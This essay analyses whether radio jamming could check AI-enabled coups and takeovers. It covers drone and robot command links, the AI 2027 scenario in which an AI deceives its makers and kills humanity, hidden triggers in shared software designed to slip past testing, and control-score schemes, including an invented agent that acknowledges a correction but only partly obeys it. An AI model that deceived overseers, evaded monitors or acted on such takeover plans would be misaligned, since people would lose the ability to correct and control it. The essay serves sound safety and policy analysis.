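An order to surround a parliament and let nobody in is a mission order, short enough to get through heavy jamming. Under a flawed command structure, it would also travel over the army's official network, which is presumably the one the army has protected best. Jamming that starts after the robots have received the order would not stop them from setting out.

The outcome then depends on what the robots do when they lose contact. A machine that returns to base would no longer take part in the coup, but a ground robot that holds its position would keep blocking a door, which may be all the plotter wanted. An army might choose that setting without considering coups, because holding position seems cautious for a machine that can't fall out of the sky.

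Secretly loyal machines might need only a trigger. Suppose the sender transmits it once a minute and jamming blocks 95% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, each machine still has about a 95% chance of receiving the trigger within an hour. The machines could instead act on a date stored in advance, which requires no message. A quartz clock that gains or loses two seconds a day is still right to within a minute after a month without contact. But a stored date can't take account of events, such as the president being abroad that day.

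In this scenario a missing link does protect the machines, because a hacker has to reach them. Some Russian V2U drones carry no communication equipment, so nobody could break into them by radio in flight. An owner who noticed an intrusion early enough could also disconnect the machines that had not yet been hacked. But an intruder can prepare weeks ahead, while the machines sit in depots connected to maintenance networks, and then the hack also needs only a trigger. Disabling machines is even easier than taking control of them, as the Russian attack on Viasat's modems showed.

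The secret build-up scenario is the most exposed to jamming because the national army is still intact, hostile to the plotter and equipped with its own jammers. Drones might be able to carry out the opening attack using stored faces and addresses, but without a link they would miss a minister who had slept somewhere else. Patrolling a capital takes much longer and depends more on fresh information.

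Even a drone patrol can manage without radio. If 1,000 drones are in the air and each flies for 30 minutes, 2,000 land every hour. Each could exchange data by cable while recharging at a dock, so no drone's orders would be much more than half an hour old. That is recent enough to enforce a curfew but not to follow a particular car. The docks would also be fixed targets. Jamming would help, but an army that still had its commanders would probably win by attacking the docks and the factories.

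### A takeover that leaves the drones until last

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, with two alternative endings. In the "race" ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 in autumn 2027 to keep using an AI system that shows signs of working against its makers. The system designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve it instead of the company. By December, senior officials and military leaders are talking to Agent-5 for hours every day.

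In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying AI weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both countries bring AI into their armed forces and set up special economic zones for new factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two governments agree to replace their AI systems with a shared one, Consensus-1. The agreement is really a bargain between the two AI systems, neither of which serves its government.

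In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread unnoticed and then sets them off with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

Armed drones attack the public only in this last step, when hardly anybody is left to jam them. Everything before it depends on links that people want to keep open: video calls between officials and Agent-5, factory networks, and the phones and augmented-reality glasses through which Agent-5 instructs construction workers. According to a summary on the AI 2027 website, the AI has by this stage captured the government so thoroughly that a shutdown is very unlikely. The diseases need no link once they are spreading, and clocks could trigger the spray without one.

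Kokotajlo and colleagues also explain why Agent-5 waits. It could plausibly attempt an open coup in December 2027, but people could probably still "pull the plug". Anyone with the authority and the will could have the power and cables to data centres on American soil cut, without needing an electronic warfare unit. Radio jamming would add little at that point, because the AI has few robots to command. This fits Kokotajlo's view, given in an interview with Rodriguez, that once human-level AI exists in data centres, its influence on the physical world depends mainly on getting robots and infrastructure.

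Other scenarios use even less hardware. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which the AI Futures Project published after *AI 2027*, calls it "all-too-plausible" that a chief executive could become dictator of the world. Forethought describes two conventional coups that jamming every drone in the country would not affect. In one, a head of state uses superhuman political and legal advice to win elections, spy on opponents and finally dissolve the legislature. In the other, a few officers hack the AI adviser that most of the army relies on, and it tells everybody at once that a coup already has broad support.

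### Ten million drones and one leader

In March 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a small group or even a single leader could in theory control 10 million autonomous drones, according to Business Today (2026). He contrasted the drones with soldiers, who can question an unlawful command.

Jamming would probably prevent this if one AI system flew all 10 million drones live, since people near the targets could jam the radio links. But Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a swarm of "fully automated armed drones" (quoted in UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*). A leader could give all of them the same order in one broadcast of about 200 bits.

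According to The Decoder, Amodei's main worry about such weapons is that too few people would have "fingers on the button". DroneXL (2026) similarly interprets the warning as being about AI removing the accountability that many people now share. By this measure, drone warfare is safest when humans pilot the drones live. Every FPV pilot in Ukraine can decline to attack. If each pilot flew ten drones a day, an army that launched 10 million a day would need a million pilots to cooperate.

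Jamming therefore makes it harder for a data centre to pilot every drone. But it also gives armies that don't use fibre-optic cable a reason to do without human pilots, which makes the scenario Amodei describes easier to reach.

### A few battalions in a capital

A coup can succeed with fewer than 10 million drones. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and notes that some plotters needed only a few battalions, as long as they kept other forces from intervening. Nobody normally jams a capital, partly because the government needs its own phones and radios there.

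The short distances in a capital also help the plotter. Suppose the plotter's command vehicle has a 1-watt transmitter and is 300 metres from the robots around a parliament. By the earlier free-space formula, a 50-watt jammer has to come within about 670 metres to break the link to the example receiver, or within about 450 metres if all the antennas are near the ground. For a short order with the processing gain in the earlier table, the free-space figure falls to 15 metres, so the jammer's crew would have to be among the robots.

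So an on-site commander could keep even a fairly demanding link working. Command would still be centralized in the politically important sense, because one person would control all the forces at the parliament. Jamming makes such control hard from a distant data centre, but a person staging a coup has little need to be far away. An AI system could also run on computers in the vehicle.

Defenders would also have to notice the coup, work out which units had joined it, find jammers and bring them within a few hundred metres of the robots. If the robots took the parliament in an hour, most of this would have to happen within that hour, whereas Kyiv's jamming zones took years to build.

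### Who does the jamming

A country's armed forces own most of its powerful jammers. In the scenarios where a plotter captures those forces, the plotter probably gets the jammers too, and may have more use for them than the government does.

Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 shows why. The officers behind it coordinated partly through a WhatsApp group, and soldiers occupied the state broadcaster. But they failed to cut off President Erdoğan, who appeared on a private television channel by video call and asked people to take to the streets. The coup had largely collapsed by morning. Jamming every phone in the country would have hurt both sides, but probably the president more, because he needed to reach millions of people and the plotters needed to reach only a limited number of officers.

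Machines that no longer need radio make this difference larger. A plotter whose robots already have their orders can jam every frequency around them, much as an army that flies mostly fibre-optic drones can. Loyal units nearby then lose contact with the government and one another. A human battalion commander who hears shooting at the parliament might march there without orders, but a loyal robot battalion that waits for an authenticated order would stay in its barracks. The plotter could therefore keep it out of the fight without hacking or firing at it.

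Jamming also threatens one of the safeguards. Forethought suggests giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch under human control, hard-coded so that it doesn't depend on a neural network behaving as intended. The switch works only if its signal arrives. The sender can repeat the signal, as with the trigger, so a plotter would have to keep jamming it for as long as the coup lasted or block it at the robots themselves.

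The alternative is a weapon that stops unless it regularly receives fresh permission, on the same principle as the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Jamming the permission signal would then stop a coup, but only after the last permission expired. If each permission lasts 24 hours, the coup may be over before the robots stop, but if it lasts one hour, a foreign enemy could disarm the whole army by jamming it for that long. An army that expects to fight under jamming will want the longer period, especially if its enemies are good at jamming.

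The table brings the routes together. Its last row gives the live-piloted swarm for comparison, though none of the scenarios above depends on one.

| Route | Link it needs at the moment of action | Who could jam it | Would jamming stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | One order over the official network, then occasional changes | Units outside the plot, rival states | Rarely, because the order probably arrives first |
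| Secret loyalties | A short trigger, or none if the date is stored | Hardly anyone, since nobody knows to try | Almost never |
| Hacking | Access to the machines, perhaps weeks earlier, then a trigger | The owner, by disconnecting its own machines | Only if the owner acts before the break-in |
| Secret build-up | Orders to a new force and fresh information about targets | The national army and police | It could weaken the patrols more than the first strike |
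| Conventional coup or quiet takeover | Phones, office networks, television | More likely the plotters than the defenders | No |
| Race ending: capture of government and robot build-up | Data-centre cables and factory networks | The government, which wants them to work | No, though cutting off the data centres early would |
| Race ending: biological attack | None, or clocks to time the spray | Nobody | No |
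| Race ending: drones against survivors | Occasional orders and sightings | Survivors, if they have jammers | It might delay the drones in some places |
| Swarm piloted live from a data centre | Continuous video and commands | Anyone with a jammer near the target | Usually |

### The case for jamming as a safeguard

The table may be too pessimistic about the forces that a plotter fails to capture. A rival state has its own jammers, which the plotters don't control. It could jam a high-orbit communications satellite from home if its territory lies within the satellite's receiving beam. This wouldn't cut a commander's link to robots 300 metres away, but it could stop that commander from directing forces in the rest of the country. The rival would have to be willing to attack the satellites of a state that may have nuclear weapons, while it isn't clear who controls those weapons.

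Local forces have fewer scruples of that kind. Police departments and regional governments could own small jammers like those in Ukraine's trenches. One jammer beside a government building would seriously hinder anyone trying to fly radio-controlled drones into it. A coup that doesn't succeed within days can turn into a civil war with front lines. Both sides would then have time to deploy jammers, and Ukraine's experience would become much more relevant.

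The threat of jamming may have a more important effect before any coup. An army that expects to lose its links has to give local commanders the authority and access keys to fight without headquarters, which makes it harder to seize the whole army from one place. Forethought recommends two ways of preventing any one person from controlling too many autonomous weapons. Small groups of weapons could answer to different officers, or large groups could act only on orders that several people had approved. Jamming makes joint approval less reliable. If each of three separately transmitted approvals has a 70% chance of getting through, all three arrive only 34% of the time. An officer near the weapons has a much shorter link, which is harder to jam. The fear of jamming could therefore push an army towards local human command, one of the two arrangements Forethought recommends for political reasons.

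Separate control almost rules out seizing the whole army, but it doesn't rule out seizing "a few battalions". If an army has 20 separately controlled battalions and a plotter has a 20% chance of capturing each one, independently of the others, the chance of capturing all 20 is about one in 100 trillion, but the chance of capturing at least three is 79%. Three may be enough for a coup if the other battalions wait to see who wins, but the plotter loses if they march on the capital.

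The calculation's assumption of independence would also fail if every battalion ran the same software, since one hidden flaw or loyalty could then affect all 20. And the safeguard depends on the local commander being a person. An army could respond to jamming by putting a human officer with each group of machines, or by putting more of the officer's judgement into the machines. Either would let the unit keep fighting without its link, but only the first adds a person who can refuse an illegal order.

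Few people who write about AI takeover have discussed electronic warfare directly. *Drone Wars Endgame* does, but as part of a forecast about wars between armies. In a comment, its writer points out that smart meters already organize themselves into radio mesh networks, and expects armies to adapt the method to moving machines. If that is right, jamming will become a weaker safeguard over time, and relying on it against a force as advanced as the ones in these scenarios would be unwise.

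### Buterin's argument for local security

The fullest published argument for keeping control of defences widely distributed is a reply to *AI 2027* that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in July 2025. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin's main objection to the scenario is that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. If its world can cure ageing by 2029, he argues, it should also be able to protect its buildings against germs.

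The biological attack matters here because jamming can't stop it. Buterin estimates that better air filtering and ventilation could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, telling people immediately that they're infected could cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut the spread by a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so even measles would barely spread. These are rough guesses, and an AI designing a weapon could try to get round the defences. But Buterin's argument doesn't require the defences to work perfectly, because an AI that already held a strong position might not risk an attack that would probably fail in part.

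Buterin names three conditions for this to work. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security, including defence against drones. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack all those defences at once. It must also not control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. Buterin thinks the first condition may or may not hold, since some countries have centralized police and others don't, and governments could still choose locally developed, open-source technology instead of a single supplier.

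Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, and that real events would probably be messier than the scenario. But he distinguishes between preventing a sudden total victory and preventing Consensus-1 from winning the war that follows. Even if superintelligent hackers couldn't break into France's power grid and networks, for example, France would still have to beat "a huge force of robots/drones/etc." from the factories of both the United States and China.

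The scenario's numbers support him. If production starts at a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubles every year, the factories will have built about 30 million by mid-2030. If one in twenty were made for fighting, that would be 1.5 million, against roughly 200,000 active French troops. France could afford the roughly 360 jammers needed to cover the country without overlap, at the free-space range given earlier. But the scenario's robots would hardly depend on the kind of link those jammers break. Jamming might disrupt Consensus-1's coordination somewhat, as it would any army's, without offsetting its numerical advantage of more than seven to one.

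Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, replied to Kokotajlo that Buterin's first condition was meant to answer this point. If authority were local, there might be no single military under Consensus-1's control, even in the United States. Finnveden doubted that AI-run police forces could hold out against a national military, but thought the government might well buy AI for different military units from different companies. Kokotajlo expected that it would not, because using several companies would slow the country down in its race with China, U.S. leaders would already believe OpenBrain's AI was safe, and the AI would lobby them to leave things as they were.

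Using different suppliers may not be enough either. Finnveden's deeper worry is that all their AI systems could be misaligned and agree to overthrow humanity and share the gains. Tom Davidson, another of the three, asked why one of the systems wouldn't instead expose the rest in return for a reward from humans. Finnveden favoured offering such rewards but doubted that people would credibly offer enough. They did not settle the matter, which probably depends on how much more capable than people the systems are by then.

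Another commenter, the AI researcher Abram Demski, raised the problem that AI systems could fail to produce the defences that would stop them, or produce poor ones. In the race ending, they design nearly all new technology, and the best of them are on the same side. The problem applies to jammers as much as to air filters, and a town that bought its jammers from the robots' manufacturer would face it. Simple jammers like those soldiers in Ukraine already use would be harder to sabotage, but they would work mainly against machines that still needed a radio link.

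## 2025 to 2026: control through shared software when the link is cut

A town that bought its jammers from another company might still have to worry about the robots' manufacturer, because the robots in its own streets could come from that manufacturer too. They might carry their own cameras, maps and AI model and work without radio. Jamming cuts robots off from their commander and from each other, but it leaves the software they already carry in place. If they all run one model from one supplier and take their updates through one channel, whoever controls the supplier can influence what each robot does after its link fails. This is the main objection to treating decentralized hardware as a safeguard.

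### Millions of robots and one update

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organization RAND, makes this argument about civilian robots. It warns that millions of robots could be a software update away from "embodying AI-enabled adversaries". Its worst cases involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The paper covers the cars, delivery drones and household machines that Americans buy for themselves, and leaves out robots that an enemy state builds and sends to war. It compares a hijacked robot to an insider threat because the robot is already in the home, port or office it could attack.

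The main example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, self-driving vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the highways and hijacked locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the two ports handle a third of the country's container shipping.

Blocking a highway is much easier than using explosives, because a car only has to stop in its lane, while somebody (or a very capable robot) has to obtain and load the explosives. The paper describes a possible future and reports no test in which an update turned a fleet against its owners. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise on the same idea, called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played the senior committee that advises the US president on national security.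 Such an exercise can show how officials might react, but it is little evidence of how likely the attack is.

There is better evidence that one update can disable many machines. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not stay running long enough to download the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike caused the crashes by accident, but an attacker could do the same on purpose.

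Vermeer and colleagues add that a robot without enough onboard computing to run a large AGI model is probably less useful to an adversary who has such a model. The adversary could still run the model in a data centre and send the robot instructions, but the robot would then need a link. A hijacked delivery robot with a small computer could follow a stored instruction to drive to a junction and stop. If a police officer started pushing it off the road, it might need help from the data centre to respond, and the city could cut off that help by switching off the mobile network.

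Jamming protects people best against robots with little onboard computing, but unfortunately it is also why armies are adding more onboard computing. The computers needed to run a large model are far too expensive for a $500 drone, but not for a lorry.

### What separated copies would need

If a hostile update reaches a million robots and they then lose contact with everyone, they need more than the same model to act together. Each robot must also be able to determine when to start and which part of the plan is its own.

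The update can assign tasks to the robots in advance. For example, it could contain a list of road junctions and a rule that assigns them by serial number, so that each robot can determine its junction without communicating. A stored plan can't reassign the work of robots that break down, but an attacker with a million robots can send several to each junction.

Timing an attack is harder. A date stored in memory can trigger it without a message, but a tester can check for this by running a copy of the software with its clock set a year ahead. An attacker might therefore add a condition that tests rarely reproduce, such as six hours without contact. Researchers have shown that AI models can have hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular cue, and that ordinary safety testing can miss them.

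If robots have to recognize the cue for themselves, some may attack too early. If each of a million robots has a one-in-a-million chance per day of mistaking something else for the cue, then on average one robot a day attacks early and gives the owners a warning. If the chance is one in a billion, there is a 97% chance of no false start in a month. The cue therefore has to be very distinctive, but the stricter it is, the more robots will miss it when it comes.

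Copies of a more capable model might coordinate without a prepared plan if they all had the same evidence, because each could predict that the others would reach the same conclusion and act on that prediction. But robots in different places see different things, like the two groups at the mountain passes, so even identical models can reach different conclusions.

Sabotage avoids nearly all of these difficulties. If every machine in an army shuts down at a preset time, none of them has to divide up targets or guess what the others are doing. It is therefore much clearer how shared software could cause mass failure than how it could produce a coordinated robot army. Mass failure may be enough for an attacker who has other forces ready.

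### Old orders and mixed versions

Machines that lose contact at different times hold different orders. If 40% of the robots lose contact on Monday and a plotter switches the target from the parliament to the television station on Tuesday, the force splits between the two targets. The plotter can avoid this by never changing the plan, but the plan then becomes more out of date each day.

New software versions also reach machines at different times. Suppose machines take updates only at their depots, and each has a 10% chance of visiting one on any given day. Suppose also that the owner has a 2% chance per day of discovering that the latest update is hostile.

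| Days since the hostile update | Share of machines that have it | Chance that the owner has discovered it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 45% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 70% |

An attacker who needs only half the fleet can act within a week, but one who wants nearly all of it has to accept a large risk of discovery. These estimates use invented rates, and if the fleet updated by radio every night, the attacker would get almost all of it at once.

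If jamming cuts a unit off before the hostile update arrives, the unit keeps its old software and continues to follow its owner's orders. A unit cut off just after the update keeps running the hostile version, and the owner can't send a correction until the link returns or someone connects to the machines by cable.

Owners also change software. Russia's "1001" firmware must have considerably reduced the Chinese manufacturer's influence over the converted drones, but most of that influence passed to the volunteers who wrote the firmware, because all the service centres installed the same replacement. Smaller changes that differ between units create more variety. If one brigade retrains its recognition software on local vehicles and another fits a different camera, a hostile routine written for the standard version may fail on both. It may still work if the brigades changed only the steering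 and recognition software and the routine is hidden in a larger model.

### Many makers, fewer components

Ukraine is the best example of variety, with hundreds of drone makers and dozens of guidance systems. No single company could have turned off all of Ukraine's drones with an update. Human pilots also controlled many of those drones until the end of the flight, and these drones contained little software worth hijacking.

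This variety came from volunteers and small workshops building whatever they could, not from a plan to defend against a plot, and soldiers have often found it a nuisance. The universal ground station, the TFL-1 guidance module and Swarmer's onboard software are convenient, and their use is slowly making the fleet more uniform.

How much a shared component matters depends on what its supplier can do with it. Nvidia evidently could not stop Russia from putting its computers in drones, so a shared chip doesn't let its maker control the drone. The chip might still contain a flaw that an attacker could exploit in every drone that has it.

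With an open-source autopilot such as PX4, many manufacturers can run the same code while each decides when to take a new version. Anyone can also read the changes, though this doesn't always catch malicious code. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer noticed that logins were taking half a second longer than they should and traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a small compression tool used in many Linux systems. Somebody had spent about two years winning the trust of the tool's maintainer before inserting the backdoor. The discovery was largely luck, but it came when the backdoor had reached few systems beyond test versions.

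AI models are harder to inspect than code because nobody can find hidden behaviour by reading a model's parameters. Two manufacturers that adapt the same base model could inherit the same hidden behaviour even if they share no update channel and have never dealt with each other. This is a bigger concern for large language models than for the small recognition networks on most of today's drones. A network with 10 million parameters that only finds vehicles in a picture is too simple to plan a coup, but it might ignore vehicles with a certain marking.

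### One software stack or five

Suppose an army has 100,000 machines and each software supplier has a 5% chance of falling under hostile control in a given year. If one supplier provides all the software, there is a 5% chance of losing the whole army. If five independent suppliers each provide a fifth, the chance of losing everything is

$$0.05^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{-7},$$

or about one in three million. The chance of losing at least one fifth, however, is

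$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%.$$

The expected number of hostile machines is 5,000 either way. Using five suppliers makes a total loss extremely unlikely and a partial loss much more likely.

| Arrangement | At least a fifth hostile | More than half hostile | All hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, 5% risk | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Five independent suppliers, 5% risk each | 23% | 0.1% | 0.00003% |
| The same five, plus a shared component with a 2% risk | 24% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
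| Five independent suppliers, 15% risk each | 56% | 2.7% | 0.008% |

The shared component in the third row could be a base model or a code library. It raises the risk of losing everything from one in three million to one in fifty, which removes most of the benefit of having five suppliers. An army that judges its risk by the number of companies it has contracts with could miss this.

The last row assumes that the army spreads a fixed security budget over five products and checks each one less well. Even if this triples the risk per supplier, the army is less likely to lose more than half its machines than with one supplier, but it is more likely than not to lose a fifth of them. A fifth could be enough to seize a capital if jamming keeps orders from reaching the other four-fifths and they stay in their barracks.

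The risks also depend on who is attacking. A criminal gang that breaks into one company may have no way into the other four, but for a government that can give secret orders to every company in its territory, those companies are much closer to a single supplier.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 two American courts had to consider how much influence a supplier keeps over an AI model after delivering it. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered his department to require its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Challenges under those laws go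 to different courts.

On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. According to the order, once the department has deployed a copy of Claude, Anthropic can't access it, change it, shut it down or see what users type. The copy doesn't change by itself. To update it, the department has to replace it with a newly trained model, which the department and its cloud providers test first. The government had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but it produced no evidence of a way to do so and later backed away from the claim.

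On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national-security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic helped fix the problem, according to the California order.

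Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no remote "kill switch". Bot Mutiny, a website that follows AI disputes, reports in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) that the majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

The judges disagreed mainly about intent. The law covers the risk that somebody may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology industry association, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control, with no bad motive required. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was about deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA,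 whose members sell to the government, objects that a company's open contract terms could now make it a security risk.

The two rulings conflict less about the technology than their results suggest. The California court looked largely at the copy the department already had, while the appeals court gave more weight to future versions. Anthropic has no live control over a deployed copy of Claude, so there is no link to jam. But an army that replaces its model every few months to keep up with its rivals gives the supplier a new chance to influence it each time. Tests between replacements are the main protection, but they might miss deliberately hidden behaviour.

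Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential AI supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer's institute, the America First Policy Institute, supports the government's side, and Thayer filed a brief for it. The argument is a decent reason to choose another supplier, which the California court agreed the department could do, but it is much weaker as evidence that this supplier would sabotage its own product.

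Supplier influence can also protect against a coup. If a company trains its model to refuse an order to surround a parliament, a head of state who controls the robots still has to overcome that refusal. But the company could use the same method to train a model that obeys its chief executive instead. A government can't easily allow the first kind of training and prevent the second, since both happen outside its control.

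The law remains unsettled. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The government was expected to appeal against the California ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

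### The order to stop

Even if a human commander's machines carry good software, jamming can block the order to stop them. Suppose a commander learns that a convoy is carrying refugees and repeats a stop order continuously. If each drone has a 20% chance of receiving the order in any given minute, about one in nine still won't have received it after ten minutes. A drone that has already locked on to the convoy from 500 metres away will hit it within 20 seconds.

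Battery life limits how long a small drone can keep fighting after a war ends. An FPV drone comes down within the hour, and a drone with a range of 200 km that flies at 100 km/h comes down within about two hours, so neither can fight on for decades as Lieutenant Onoda did. Ground robots that can wait without moving, and machines that recharge themselves, have no such limit. They would need a way to detect that a war had ended.

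*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how human control over military AI agents can fail even when an order arrives. An agent might interpret the order differently from the commander, or give its own evidence more weight than the commander's. It might also formally accept a correction, then make plans that avoid its effect. A drone that follows fixed waypoints can't do any of this, so more capable onboard software creates new ways to lose control.

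Sahoo's remedy is to measure control continuously. A "control quality score" takes the lowest of six measures, each between 0 and 1, so that one serious failure can't hide behind five good results. One of the six depends on the time $t$ since the agent last synchronized with its operator:

$$\text{score} = \min(n_1, \ldots, n_6), \qquad n_5 = \max\left(1 - \frac{t}{t_{\max}},\ 0\right)$$

Below 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions. Below 0.2, it switches to a predefined safe behaviour and does nothing on its own initiative. If $t_{\max}$ is an hour, a drone that can't reach its operator reaches the first limit after 24 minutes and the second after 48. The first limit applies sooner if the drone misses a check-in.

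An invented mission shows how the system is meant to work. Eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing and check in every 15 minutes. At 23 minutes an enemy feeds them false sensor data, and three of them come to believe in a target that the operator hasn't endorsed. At 28 minutes the commander tells them to ignore it. Two comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. At 33 minutes the commander resets that drone's beliefs, and by 45 minutes all eight are back to normal.

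The commander needs a working link for each of those corrections. If the enemy had also jammed the drones from minute 20, the commander could not have seen or corrected the false belief. The missed check-in at minute 30 would have provided real protection by restricting the drones to reversible actions, but by then they would have spent seven minutes acting on false data without supervision. The mission is only an illustration, so it can't show how often any of this would work in practice.

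An enemy can also exploit this protection by deliberately making control look poor so that the agents restrict themselves, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". Sahoo's examples include feeding in anomalous data and faking evidence that a good sensor is compromised. Jamming for 48 minutes would be a cruder way to get the same result. Sahoo suggests keeping the exact thresholds secret and varying them, which makes them harder to exploit precisely but doesn't help much against an enemy who can keep jamming.

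### Updates, suppliers and command

Vermeer and colleagues propose that robots should accept software updates only while parked and plugged into an authorized charging station. Nobody could then alter a robot by radio while it was working. But a wired connection doesn't ensure that the update itself is safe. If somebody had put a hostile version of the "1001" firmware on its developers' server, the Russian service centres would have installed it.

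Wired updates are also slow. Fifty technicians who each update 20 machines a day would need ten days to update a fleet of 10,000. Patt estimates that a new weapon system works best for only about two weeks, so an army at war would probably find a ten-day delay hard to accept.

An army could require two digital signatures on every update, one from the supplier and one from its own testers, so that neither could change the machines alone. But an urgent repair would also have to wait for both signatures.
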